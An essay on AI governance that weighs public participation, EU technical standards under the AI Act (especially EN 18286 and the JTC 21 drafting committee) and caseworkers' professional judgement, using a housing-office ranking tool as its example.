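# Participation, technical standards and professional judgement in the governance of AI systems

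## Participation, standards and professional judgement: the basic ideas

Public agencies, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whose application to read first, which patient to call in and which candidate to interview. Governing such a system means deciding who chooses it, who checks it and who may depart from its output. Workers and affected people can take part in these decisions. Technical standards can set in advance how companies build and test the system and how organisations run it. The official, nurse or caseworker handling a case can keep the authority to judge it on its particulars.

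Suppose a city housing office receives more applications for emergency help than its staff can read in a week, and a software company offers a tool that ranks them by urgency. The managers want to clear the backlog and reach the worst cases first. The caseworkers want to know what the ranking is based on and whether they will have to answer for ignoring it. Applicants want a fair place in the queue, and some don't want software to sort them at all. The company wants a specification it can meet, and it may want to keep secret how its model works. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of language models in public agencies, warns that restrictive purchasing contracts can make it hard for workers to find out about the model they use.

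The office, as the tool's deployer, faces a deployment decision about whether to use the tool, for what purpose and under what conditions. It may revisit that decision every year or so, but until then the decision applies to everyone in the queue. A caseworker faces a case decision every ten minutes or so, when she has to decide what to do about a particular family with the tool's ranking on her screen.

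Correcting a bad case decision rarely changes the deployment decision behind it. An applicant who appeals may win a better place in the queue, but the system still ranks everyone else the same way. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) points out that the fault may lie in what an AI system does in aggregate, whereas appeals deal with the decisions of a single decision-maker. Conversely, a careful public debate about whether to buy the tool does not help the caseworker judge the case of a family whose landlord changed the locks after they sent in the form.

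### Degrees of participation

Participation can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to holding a veto. The best-known attempt to sort these meanings comes from American urban policy. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods, and had seen many committees that decided nothing. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power that brings people excluded from politics into decisions about goals, money and programmes. Her ladder has eight rungs, grouped into a few broad degrees.

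| Degree | Rungs on the ladder | What it would mean at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| No real part | Manipulation, therapy | Managers seat applicants on a committee to win their endorsement, or treat their objections as a problem of attitude |
| Information | Informing | The office tells applicants that it will rank their files, and how |
| Consultation | Consultation, placation | Applicants comment, or sit on an advisory panel, and the managers decide |
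| Joint decision | Partnership | Managers and an applicants' organisation negotiate the terms, and neither side can change them alone |
| Deciding alone, or nearly | Delegated power, citizen control | An applicants' body holds most of the votes, or runs the programme |

Arnstein gives real examples of the upper rungs. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. In New Haven, a neighbourhood corporation held eleven of twenty-one seats and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant, so it could hire its own planners. The money mattered as much as the seats, because residents who depend on the city's technicians can question a plan only as far as the technicians help them to. Even in New Haven, the city council kept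 a final veto.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might show 150 rungs, and that neither officials nor residents form a single bloc. Housing applicants don't either, since a rule that moves families with small children up the list moves others down. The ladder also leaves out timing. In Oakland, California, the city council must consider the recommendation of a citizens' privacy commission before it approves a surveillance technology. By Arnstein's measure this is still advice, because the council decides. But Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of public documents on three American systems, stress that the council cannot lawfully act until it has heard the advice, which gives the commission a much stronger role than an invitation to comment would.

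*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that many self-described participatory AI initiatives stay in the middle of the ladder of participation, with user surveys, one-off consultations or transparency reports that give nobody an enforceable right of influence. Of the 131 projects that Mushkani (2026) catalogued in *Voices in the Loop*, 39 are community-led and only six are public consultations. But Mushkani included a project only if its documents showed a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about the system. That test excludes much of the token participation that *The urban right to AI* criticises, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common it is. Even among these selected projects, Mushkani classes just three as co-governance.

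It also matters what people have power over. Wider access to AI tools gives nobody a say in how an agency uses them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates access from governance. Within governance, a group may have influence over the conditions of use but none over whether to use the system. Pandey and Saxena describe such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls the county's hotline. The county reported six project-specific meetings with the community. The outside stakeholders named in its process evaluation are agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists families whose data feed the score as participants, or shows that the county considered and answered the objection that the tool treats poverty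 as a sign of danger to children. Official records can omit things people said, so these gaps are stronger evidence of what counted as input than of what anyone raised. Still, the decision to deploy the tool was narrow, because its record doesn't address the main objection to deployment.

### Deliberation and polling

An agency can poll people to collect their opinions as they stand. In deliberation, people receive information, hear one another's reasons, question those who know more and may change their minds before they recommend or decide anything.

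Arnstein illustrates the difference with surveys in poor neighbourhoods, which repeatedly found that mothers most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and assumed that a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked the playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. She had no second survey to prove it, but polls in general have this weakness. A poll about a ranking tool, for example, measures views of the options that the agency chose to mention.

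In Denver, where the exchange went further, planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Nobody on the planning staff had known this, and a questionnaire about consumer education would not have revealed it. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of offering consumer education.

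People can talk at a meeting without deliberating. Elected residents in Providence, Rhode Island, spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for young children, after several Black representatives noticed that four would go to the white district and two to the Black one. An official responded with a technical account of land costs that most of the residents could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. Officials or suppliers are likely to have an even larger technical advantage when the discussion concerns an AI system. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants citizens' bodies to hear competing experts because a single set of experts can capture the discussion.

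How much people deliberate doesn't determine how much power they have. A citizens' panel may study a question for several weekends and only advise, while a referendum decides the question even if nobody has discussed it.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a published document, agreed in a standards body, that sets requirements or guidance for products or procedures. The international definition in Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that a standard serves "common and repeated use" and rests on consensus. Standards are widespread but mostly unseen. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) cites a count of more than 250 in the design of a single laptop.

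At the international level, as ISO/IEC (2009) explain, national standards bodies draft standards through technical committees of the IEC and the larger International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and other organisations take part in liaison. Most standards are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. The European Union goes further with harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. In both cases, a committee of specialists settles matters that legislators left open. Schiff doubts whether this always makes the result more rigorous or more inclusive.

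*A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) sorts standards into four types. Design standards specify the features of a product, and terminological standards fix the meaning of words, as the International Classification of Diseases does for diagnoses. Procedural standards set out the steps to take. Performance standards specify an outcome, such as the highest acceptable complication rate for an operation.

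Whether a standard prescribes a procedure or a result matters a great deal for AI. A procedure-based standard might require the housing office to have a caseworker read every file in the bottom quarter of the ranking before rejecting it. A result-based standard might require that no more than two in a hundred of the applications an expert panel considers urgent land in the bottom half, and let the company decide how to achieve this. An auditor can check the procedure from the office's records, but a tired caseworker can tick the box without reading the file. A result-based standard is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to audit, and a company can tune its tool to the measure. Schiff recognises the weaknesses of both approaches and notes that many actual standards mix the two.

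Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is awkward for either approach because regulation depends on a fairly stable class of things that cause fairly well-understood problems, and AI systems differ too much and change too fast. A model can comply with a ban on using race as an input and still learn to discriminate from postcodes. Performance tests suit a narrow function such as car braking much better than a general-purpose language model. Coglianese and Crum therefore prefer to require firms to find and manage their own risks under a plan that outsiders can audit. There is some evidence for this from chemicals and food, where such requirements have reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. Their approach is also procedural, and it governs how an organisation is managed.

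### Professional judgement

Professional judgement is a trained person's authority and ability to decide a case on its particulars, even against a rule or a recommendation. A caseworker who sees that a ranking is wrong but may not change it lacks the authority. If the caseworker may change it but has only four minutes per file and no access to the reasons for the score, they have little ability to judge the case.

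The usual case for judgement starts with facts that the rule-makers did not foresee. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* calls high-stakes public service work inherently uncertain, and the changed locks are an ordinary example because the form had no box for them. Judgement also means that somebody who has looked at the case is responsible to the person concerned and can explain the outcome. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, wanted people to stay involved in decisions about benefits and care largely for this reason. One of them described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan. This is a single second-hand story, and the same participants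 saw colleagues trust AI output without much thought, which lets errors like this through.

People who handle many cases can also notice that the rule itself is wrong. The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from the Allegheny tool. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis of how often hotline calls led to an investigation. The algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children, which workers reduced to 9% by assessing the whole situation and allowing for the model's limitations. The smaller disparity does not prove that the workers judged each child's risk more accurately, and the analysis covers the staff of only one county. But the result is evidence against the idea that human discretion can only add bias to a neutral score.

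Professional judgement sometimes does add bias. Two caseworkers can read the same file and disagree, and one caseworker may be more generous at nine in the morning than at five. Coglianese and Crum list cognitive biases and decision fatigue among the human shortcomings that AI might offset, and they ask policymakers to compare a tool's mistakes with those of the people it would assist or replace. Describing a prejudiced decision as an exercise of judgement does not help the applicant who lost out. Timmermans and Epstein observe that the opposite of standardisation may be discretion or arbitrariness, depending on the question one asks. Applicants can find it hard to tell which of the two led to the decision they received.

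### Binding the person who decides

Standards offer consistency, and outsiders can check whether an organisation has followed them. Participation offers legitimacy, meaning that people have grounds to accept even decisions that go against them, and it brings in local knowledge like that in the Denver example. A housing office has good reasons to want both, but both work by settling questions before a case arrives.

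This is partly the purpose of standards. Timmermans and Epstein note that standards can be an alternative to expert authority, because they place authority in rules and systems instead of in qualified professionals. If the office must show that its staff followed the ranking, caseworkers have to explain each override, meaning a case decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, but face no consequences for going along with a bad recommendation. After a few years, they may lose the skill of judging cases themselves. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that social work in Kentucky remained deskilled after the state withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud.

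Rules made through participation can constrain professional judgement as much as technical standards do, and professionals have more reason to follow them. Suppose that applicants and managers deliberate properly and agree that families with children under five should get housing first. A caseworker then meets a single man who needs dialysis three times a week and is sleeping in his car. If she moves him up the list, she overrules a decision the affected people made themselves, but if she doesn't, she follows a rule that most of them would probably have relaxed had they thought of him.

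The applicants could have added an exception for urgent medical need, and a standard could require the tool to accept overrides and record the reasons. Human oversight, the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its output, depart from that output and stop the system, relies on provisions like these. But exceptions and overrides also reduce the consistency that the office wanted from the tool, and an official who is tired or prejudiced can use them as easily as one who has noticed an applicant's dialysis.

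## How a technical standard comes to govern an AI system

In the European Union (EU), a standard that requires an AI system to accept overrides can gain legal effect through a long procedure in which public authorities and private bodies take turns. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the procedure in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that the process was not open enough and that a few large companies dominated it.

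Under the EU's New Approach, introduced in 1985, legislators write only essential requirements, which describe the results a product must achieve or the dangers it must deal with. Standards bodies then supply the technical detail.

### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses this method for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products covered by other EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring and access to essential public benefits. A European housing office's ranking tool would probably fall under Annex III. The tool's provider would have to manage risks, control the quality of the data, document the system, ensure that it keeps logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness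 and cybersecurity. These essential requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 adds a quality management system, a set of documented procedures and responsibilities meant to ensure that the provider meets its legal duties.

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Under the request, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

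JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its working papers are closed to outsiders. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then in progress and criticised how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

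Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then vote on the final text. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that in October 2025 the two organisations agreed to let some late AI standards skip this separate final vote if the vote at the enquiry stage is positive. This saves time, but the national bodies then have no separate vote on changes made in response to comments. After a standard is adopted, they must all make it a national standard without altering the text, so companies in Lisbon and Helsinki work from the same requirements. This rule appears on the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), another draft from JTC 21.

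An adopted standard gains special status under the AI Act only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Before citing it, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover. Providers that follow a cited standard have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat their systems as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

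### Why a voluntary standard is hard to ignore

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, a provider can instead follow other standards or devise its own method. A maker of fall detectors, for example, might devise its own after a detailed study of the risks. A provider that takes either route must document and justify its measures, with objective evidence that they meet each essential requirement, whereas one that follows a cited standard only has to record which requirements the standard covers.

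This difference may lead a small company to follow the standard. Its engineers might have a better method, but they would have to convince an authority of that without knowing in advance what evidence it would accept. For biometric systems, the Act lets a provider assess its own system if it has applied harmonised standards, and otherwise requires an outside assessment body. Standards can also affect suppliers through contracts. The enquiry draft recommends that providers tell their suppliers what quality management and staff competence they expect, so a firm that only labels training data may have to meet parts of a standard written for providers.

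The EU's timetable is further evidence of how much depends on standards. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation's preamble gives late standards, missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Legislators judged that complying without this support would cost too much, although in principle the delay was unnecessary, because EU legislators are supposed to write essential requirements that authorities can apply even without standards. Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay on sale until their design changes significantly, which gives providers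 a reason to launch early.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its stone supplier, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied partly on the European Commission's control of the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and a check of the final text before publication. The Commission accepts both responsibilities. Since the ruling, it has written guidance for the officials who check standards, and it now cites standards in the legislation section of the Official Journal instead of the notices section. But it insists that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content, and says it has no power to interfere in the substance as long as they follow the procedure and the text matches the law.

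The Court held in 2024 that the public interest in knowing the law can require the disclosure of harmonised standards. The Commission applies the ruling only to standards it has already cited. The process before citation is still disputed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a call for more openness in November.

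A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard if it believes the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A caseworkers' union or a group of housing applicants cannot formally object and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so. The Commission can also write common specifications under Article 41 of the Act, which carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to write any. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The procedure may also change, because the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation it is based on (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

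### EN 18286, the first completed case

So far, only EN 18286:2026 has completed this process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to have. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. That was nearly three and a half years after the first request. As of October 2026, the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of these models have a code of practice, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

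The enquiry draft of October 2025 gives a good idea of what EN 18286 involves, though the final wording may differ. Suppose the company behind the housing tool follows it. Senior managers adopt a quality policy and make a specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. The company states the tool's intended purpose and turns the legal requirements into specifications that are complete, unambiguous and testable. It works out what skills its staff need, makes sure they have them and keeps the evidence. It tests the tool against limits set in advance before selling it. It also writes instructions for the housing office, checks its own suppliers, controls later changes, monitors how the tool performs in use and reports serious incidents. The company documents all of this for auditors.

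The Digital Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option the original Act gave only to the very smallest.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the draft, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights when it decides what the system is for and when it validates the design. An example in the draft calls it essential to consult workers and their representatives about a system for recruiting or managing staff. But a company could consider consultation, decide against it and still conform to the standard.

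A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, so a provider with an exemplary quality management system still has to show that its tool is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. The legal effect of EN 18286 is therefore narrower than the enthusiasm for it suggests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces that the standard "changes everything". ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped to write the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports.

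### Why ISO/IEC 42001 would not do

Adopting an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, might have saved a good deal of time. Published in 2023, it describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The European Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because its concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and which an organisation usually considers in relation to its own aims. A tool that might lose a company its biggest customer is clearly a risk by this definition, while harm to a few housing applicants who never complain may look like a much smaller one. The draft of EN 18286 instead defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 does require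 organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, but it gives them a lot of freedom to decide what to do about the results, whereas a provider under the AI Act must meet the legal requirements for every high-risk system.

The draft also defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, includes what customers expect. Under the draft, a tool could meet all the expectations of the housing office's managers and still lack quality. JTC 21 adapted the clauses on leadership, policy and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex sets out the correspondence between the two texts. A company that already follows the international standard therefore has less to do to meet the draft, but it does not gain a presumption of conformity.

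Outside the EU, organisations usually follow ISO/IEC 42001 by choice or because a contract requires it. A company can pay an independent auditor to certify that it follows the standard, and a hospital or city can require the certificate before buying from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a looser document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It groups its advice under govern, map, measure and manage, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Organisations can adapt such documents to their own work more easily than they can a harmonised standard. A caseworkers' manager, for example, could add room for professional judgement without anyone's permission. But the organisation can also choose not to, and an applicant generally has no right to make it follow the framework.

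### The Commission's checklist

The Commission assesses draft standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. In other fields it often relies on outside consultants, but for AI it uses its own staff. Some criteria protect the legislators' role. For example, a standard has to be coherent with EU law and should not interpret legal requirements. Other criteria affect how much judgement is left to the people who build and use a system.

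One criterion is that the text should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". Suppose a draft required the housing tool to warn caseworkers about unreliable rankings "where appropriate". One company might show a warning on every third file and another on none. The committee could remove this discretion and make the warnings consistent by fixing a trigger, such as a field the applicant has left blank. But the family whose landlord changed the locks after they applied had filled in every field, so their caseworker would see no warning. The criterion targets only arbitrary choices, but it is hard to word a clause that excludes those and still allows reasoned ones.

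Compliance must also be objectively verifiable, through tests that others can repeat. A laboratory can easily check that the tool has an override button and logs the caseworker's reasons. Checking whether a caseworker understands why a family ranks near the bottom is much harder. Researchers could test this with real users, but the results would vary with the users' experience and workload. A committee that wants its standard cited therefore has good reason to specify the button and the log in detail and say little or nothing about understanding.

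The checklist also provides that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of an economic operator, meaning a company that makes or supplies the product. This makes sense for a kettle, which should be safe whoever made it, but much of the housing tool's safety depends on people. A caseworker needs training and more than four minutes per file to spot a bad ranking, and a standard that deals only with the product cannot require either. The employer keeps its discretion over staffing and may leave the caseworker without the time or training to use her own judgement. The AI Act places some such duties directly on deployers, but a product standard cannot spell them out.

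EN 18286 does not fit this criterion well. The whole standard is about an organisation, and the enquiry draft has entire clauses on resources and competence. The Commission still cited the standard, probably because Article 17 requires a company to organise itself in a certain way, and a standard that supports it could hardly avoid the subject. If so, an explicit legal requirement overrides the criterion. Legislators who wanted a standard on the training and time that caseworkers need could write those conditions into the law and have the Commission request one.

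### Who decides how much error is acceptable

A maximum temperature for a kettle's handle rests largely on facts about burns, but setting the acceptable error of a housing tool also requires a value judgement. If the company adjusts the tool to miss fewer urgent cases, the tool will usually mark more of the other cases as urgent too, leaving caseworkers less time for each. Tests can measure both kinds of error, but they cannot determine how many families it is acceptable to leave waiting too long in order to spare staff a given amount of extra reading. Critics of AI standards object that technical committees end up answering questions like this in documents that few of the people concerned will read. Corporate Europe Observatory similarly objects that private bodies are drafting rules with legal effect and consequences for fundamental rights.

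The European Commission replies, in essence, that the legislators have already made the important choices. Standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and the Commission checks them against those requirements before citing them. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and governments and the Parliament can object afterwards.

The accuracy requirement is a good test of this reply. Article 15 of the Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure, which is reasonable in a law that covers both tumour detection and job applications. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to set "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting test results. It also gives no figure, and refers to another draft standard for more on testing accuracy. The company could allow the tool to place two in every hundred urgent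 applications in the bottom half of the ranking, or it could allow ten. An auditor can confirm that the company set a limit, tested the tool under repeatable conditions and kept the results. The auditor can also ask whether the limit suits the tool's purpose, but the clause offers nothing to compare it with. Article 9 requires the risks that remain after all precautions to be acceptable, and the provider is again the first to judge whether they are.

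On this evidence, the Commission is right that the standard leaves the legal requirement intact. But its check before citing a standard cannot protect a choice that the legislators never made. Officials can compare a standard with the word "appropriate" and find no conflict, whatever error rate a provider later adopts under it. The usual objection is not quite right either, because on this point the committee left the provider to decide the acceptable error. Later standards on accuracy and risk management may narrow that choice, and a public enquiry would at least allow comment on a figure in one of those drafts, but not on a figure the provider picks for itself.

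The housing office will see part of the result, because Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the managers think the tool misses too many urgent cases, they can negotiate or refuse to buy it. The applicants will have a say in the error rate only if the office asks them before it decides.

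## Who writes AI standards and how much influence they have

Housing applicants who want to influence the tool before the office buys it could try to help write the standards, but they cannot apply to JTC 21 directly. Its experts usually join through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The EU also funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. Anyone else has to wait for the public enquiry.

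Companies have long supplied most of the people who write standards. This is easier to accept when a standard covers the flammability of toys than when it covers discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the investigation that led to the complaint to the Ombudsman, cites the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. *Standardised bias*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, describes a dilemma that some commentators see in this. Standards bodies can either answer the open moral questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among groups with diverging interests, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

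### Ways into the drafting room

A company, university or association that joins its national standards body, usually for a fee, can ask to sit on the body's "mirror committee" for AI. This committee follows JTC 21's work and agrees on the country's position. The national body can also appoint an expert from the member organisation to JTC 21's working groups, which draft the texts. In a working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their country. The national delegations vote on drafts and make strategic decisions, and the head of a delegation must keep to the position agreed at home.

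Anyone who wants to influence a vote therefore has to persuade a mirror committee, and a company with offices in several countries can join several. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that if he were Google, he would send his best people to Germany and France "and then echo everywhere". Another expert recalled seeing people from seven countries support the same view, then realising they all had the same line manager.

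The four EU-funded organisations are called Annex III organisations, after an annex to the 2012 regulation on standardisation. They are Small Business Standards (SBS), the consumer organisation ANEC, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They can send experts to the working groups and give opinions on drafts, but they have no vote.

Stakeholders in any CEN-CENELEC member country can comment during the public enquiry, even if they do not belong to their national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). By then the committee has made most of its choices, and outside commenters have not heard the reasons for them.

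| Route | What it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Comments, drafting in a working group if the body appoints the member's expert, and a say in the national vote | Membership fees, travel and a good deal of working time |
| EU-funded organisation | Comments, opinions and drafting in the working groups, but no vote | Staff and travel, which EU grants cover in large part |
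| Public enquiry | Comments on a finished draft | Time and enough expertise to follow the draft |

None of the four funded organisations is responsible for representing people who apply to a public agency for help. ANEC comes closest, but a housing applicant is not really a consumer. Some other groups also take part. The European Commission names 5Rights, which works on children's rights; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms. An applicants' association could ask one of these groups to raise its concerns, but could not require it to.

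An organisation without a vote can still have considerable influence. SBS, an organisation for small firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and led the group when it drafted EN 18286. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. As a business organisation, SBS may oppose a rule that only a multinational can afford to follow, but its members may also want fewer duties towards applicants and workers.

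### What it costs to take part

According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the EU pays operating grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC, and SBS received €1.65 million in action grants. These sums are for all standardisation, so only part goes to AI. ETUC, which has to cover every standard that affects workers, receives about a quarter as much as ANEC.

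The Commission's own evaluation, published in June 2025, concluded that EU funding had grown since 2015 and mostly offsets the organisations' costs. But it also found that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of standardisation skills still hold the organisations back. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering everyone's feedback while taking part in meetings was "a full-time job". An expert from another non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, which matters far more to a volunteer than to a Microsoft employee.

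Standards work also continues outside Europe. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled standards from ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on AI is called SC 42. Company employees edited six of the seven international standards for which CEN-CENELEC's progress table listed an editor. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join SC 42. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that even with that right, joining would mean doubling their resources. A group that has the resources to attend only the European meetings may therefore first see a draft after others have chosen its structure and definitions.

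### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for a list. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, added others whom posts clearly described as members, and checked some other online sources. They found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the sample. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The other 29 are not included in these groups.

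In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission instead cited a questionnaire that the task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025, covering experts' nationality and gender and the interests they represent. The results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission did not give the number of responses or a figure for any of the four groups, and the full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

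A year earlier, in January 2025, the Commission had described the committee differently. In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, it acknowledged that industry was still the majority but said civil society was clearly better represented than in standardisation for other safety laws. The membership may have changed over the year, but the Commission had no official statistics on it at either time.

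The samples could explain much of the difference. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people in the sample, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere between 39% and 68% of the members, and civil society between 6.5% and 35%, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports their membership. This seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant usually gains nothing. The questionnaire may have had the opposite bias, if answering was voluntary and people who cared about inclusiveness were more likely to reply.

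Consultants also complicate the comparison. A self-employed consultant might well choose "independent" on a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with companies. Without them, the corporate share of its sample drops from 55% to 38%. But calling all of them independent would be odd, since the sample includes several people from Deloitte and Ernst & Young, and consultants don't have to disclose publicly which client is paying them.

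The Commission's total is also of little use for estimating civil society's share. The four groups could make up more than half of the committee with civil society still at 9%, if academics and public authorities filled most of the places.

A few national bodies publish the members of their mirror committees, which have more direct influence over the vote. These lists are better evidence because they come from the bodies themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places in France and civil society held 4%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. These are only three countries, and small delegations may differ.

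Neither count of JTC 21 shows who does the work. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people really follow the subject and at most five write the standards. If all five worked for large companies, a balanced list of 200 names would make little difference. Civil society could also have influence out of proportion to its numbers, since its few experts are reportedly very active in the working groups. To measure influence, researchers would need to know who proposed each change, who objected and what the committee did about it, but this information is in minutes and working papers that outsiders cannot read.

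### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that SBS convenes. It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered. In late August the Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to review this reply.

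Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members' names and affiliations. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of standards or for how standards bodies produce them. Anjinho thought this was hard to reconcile with rulings such as *James Elliott Construction*.

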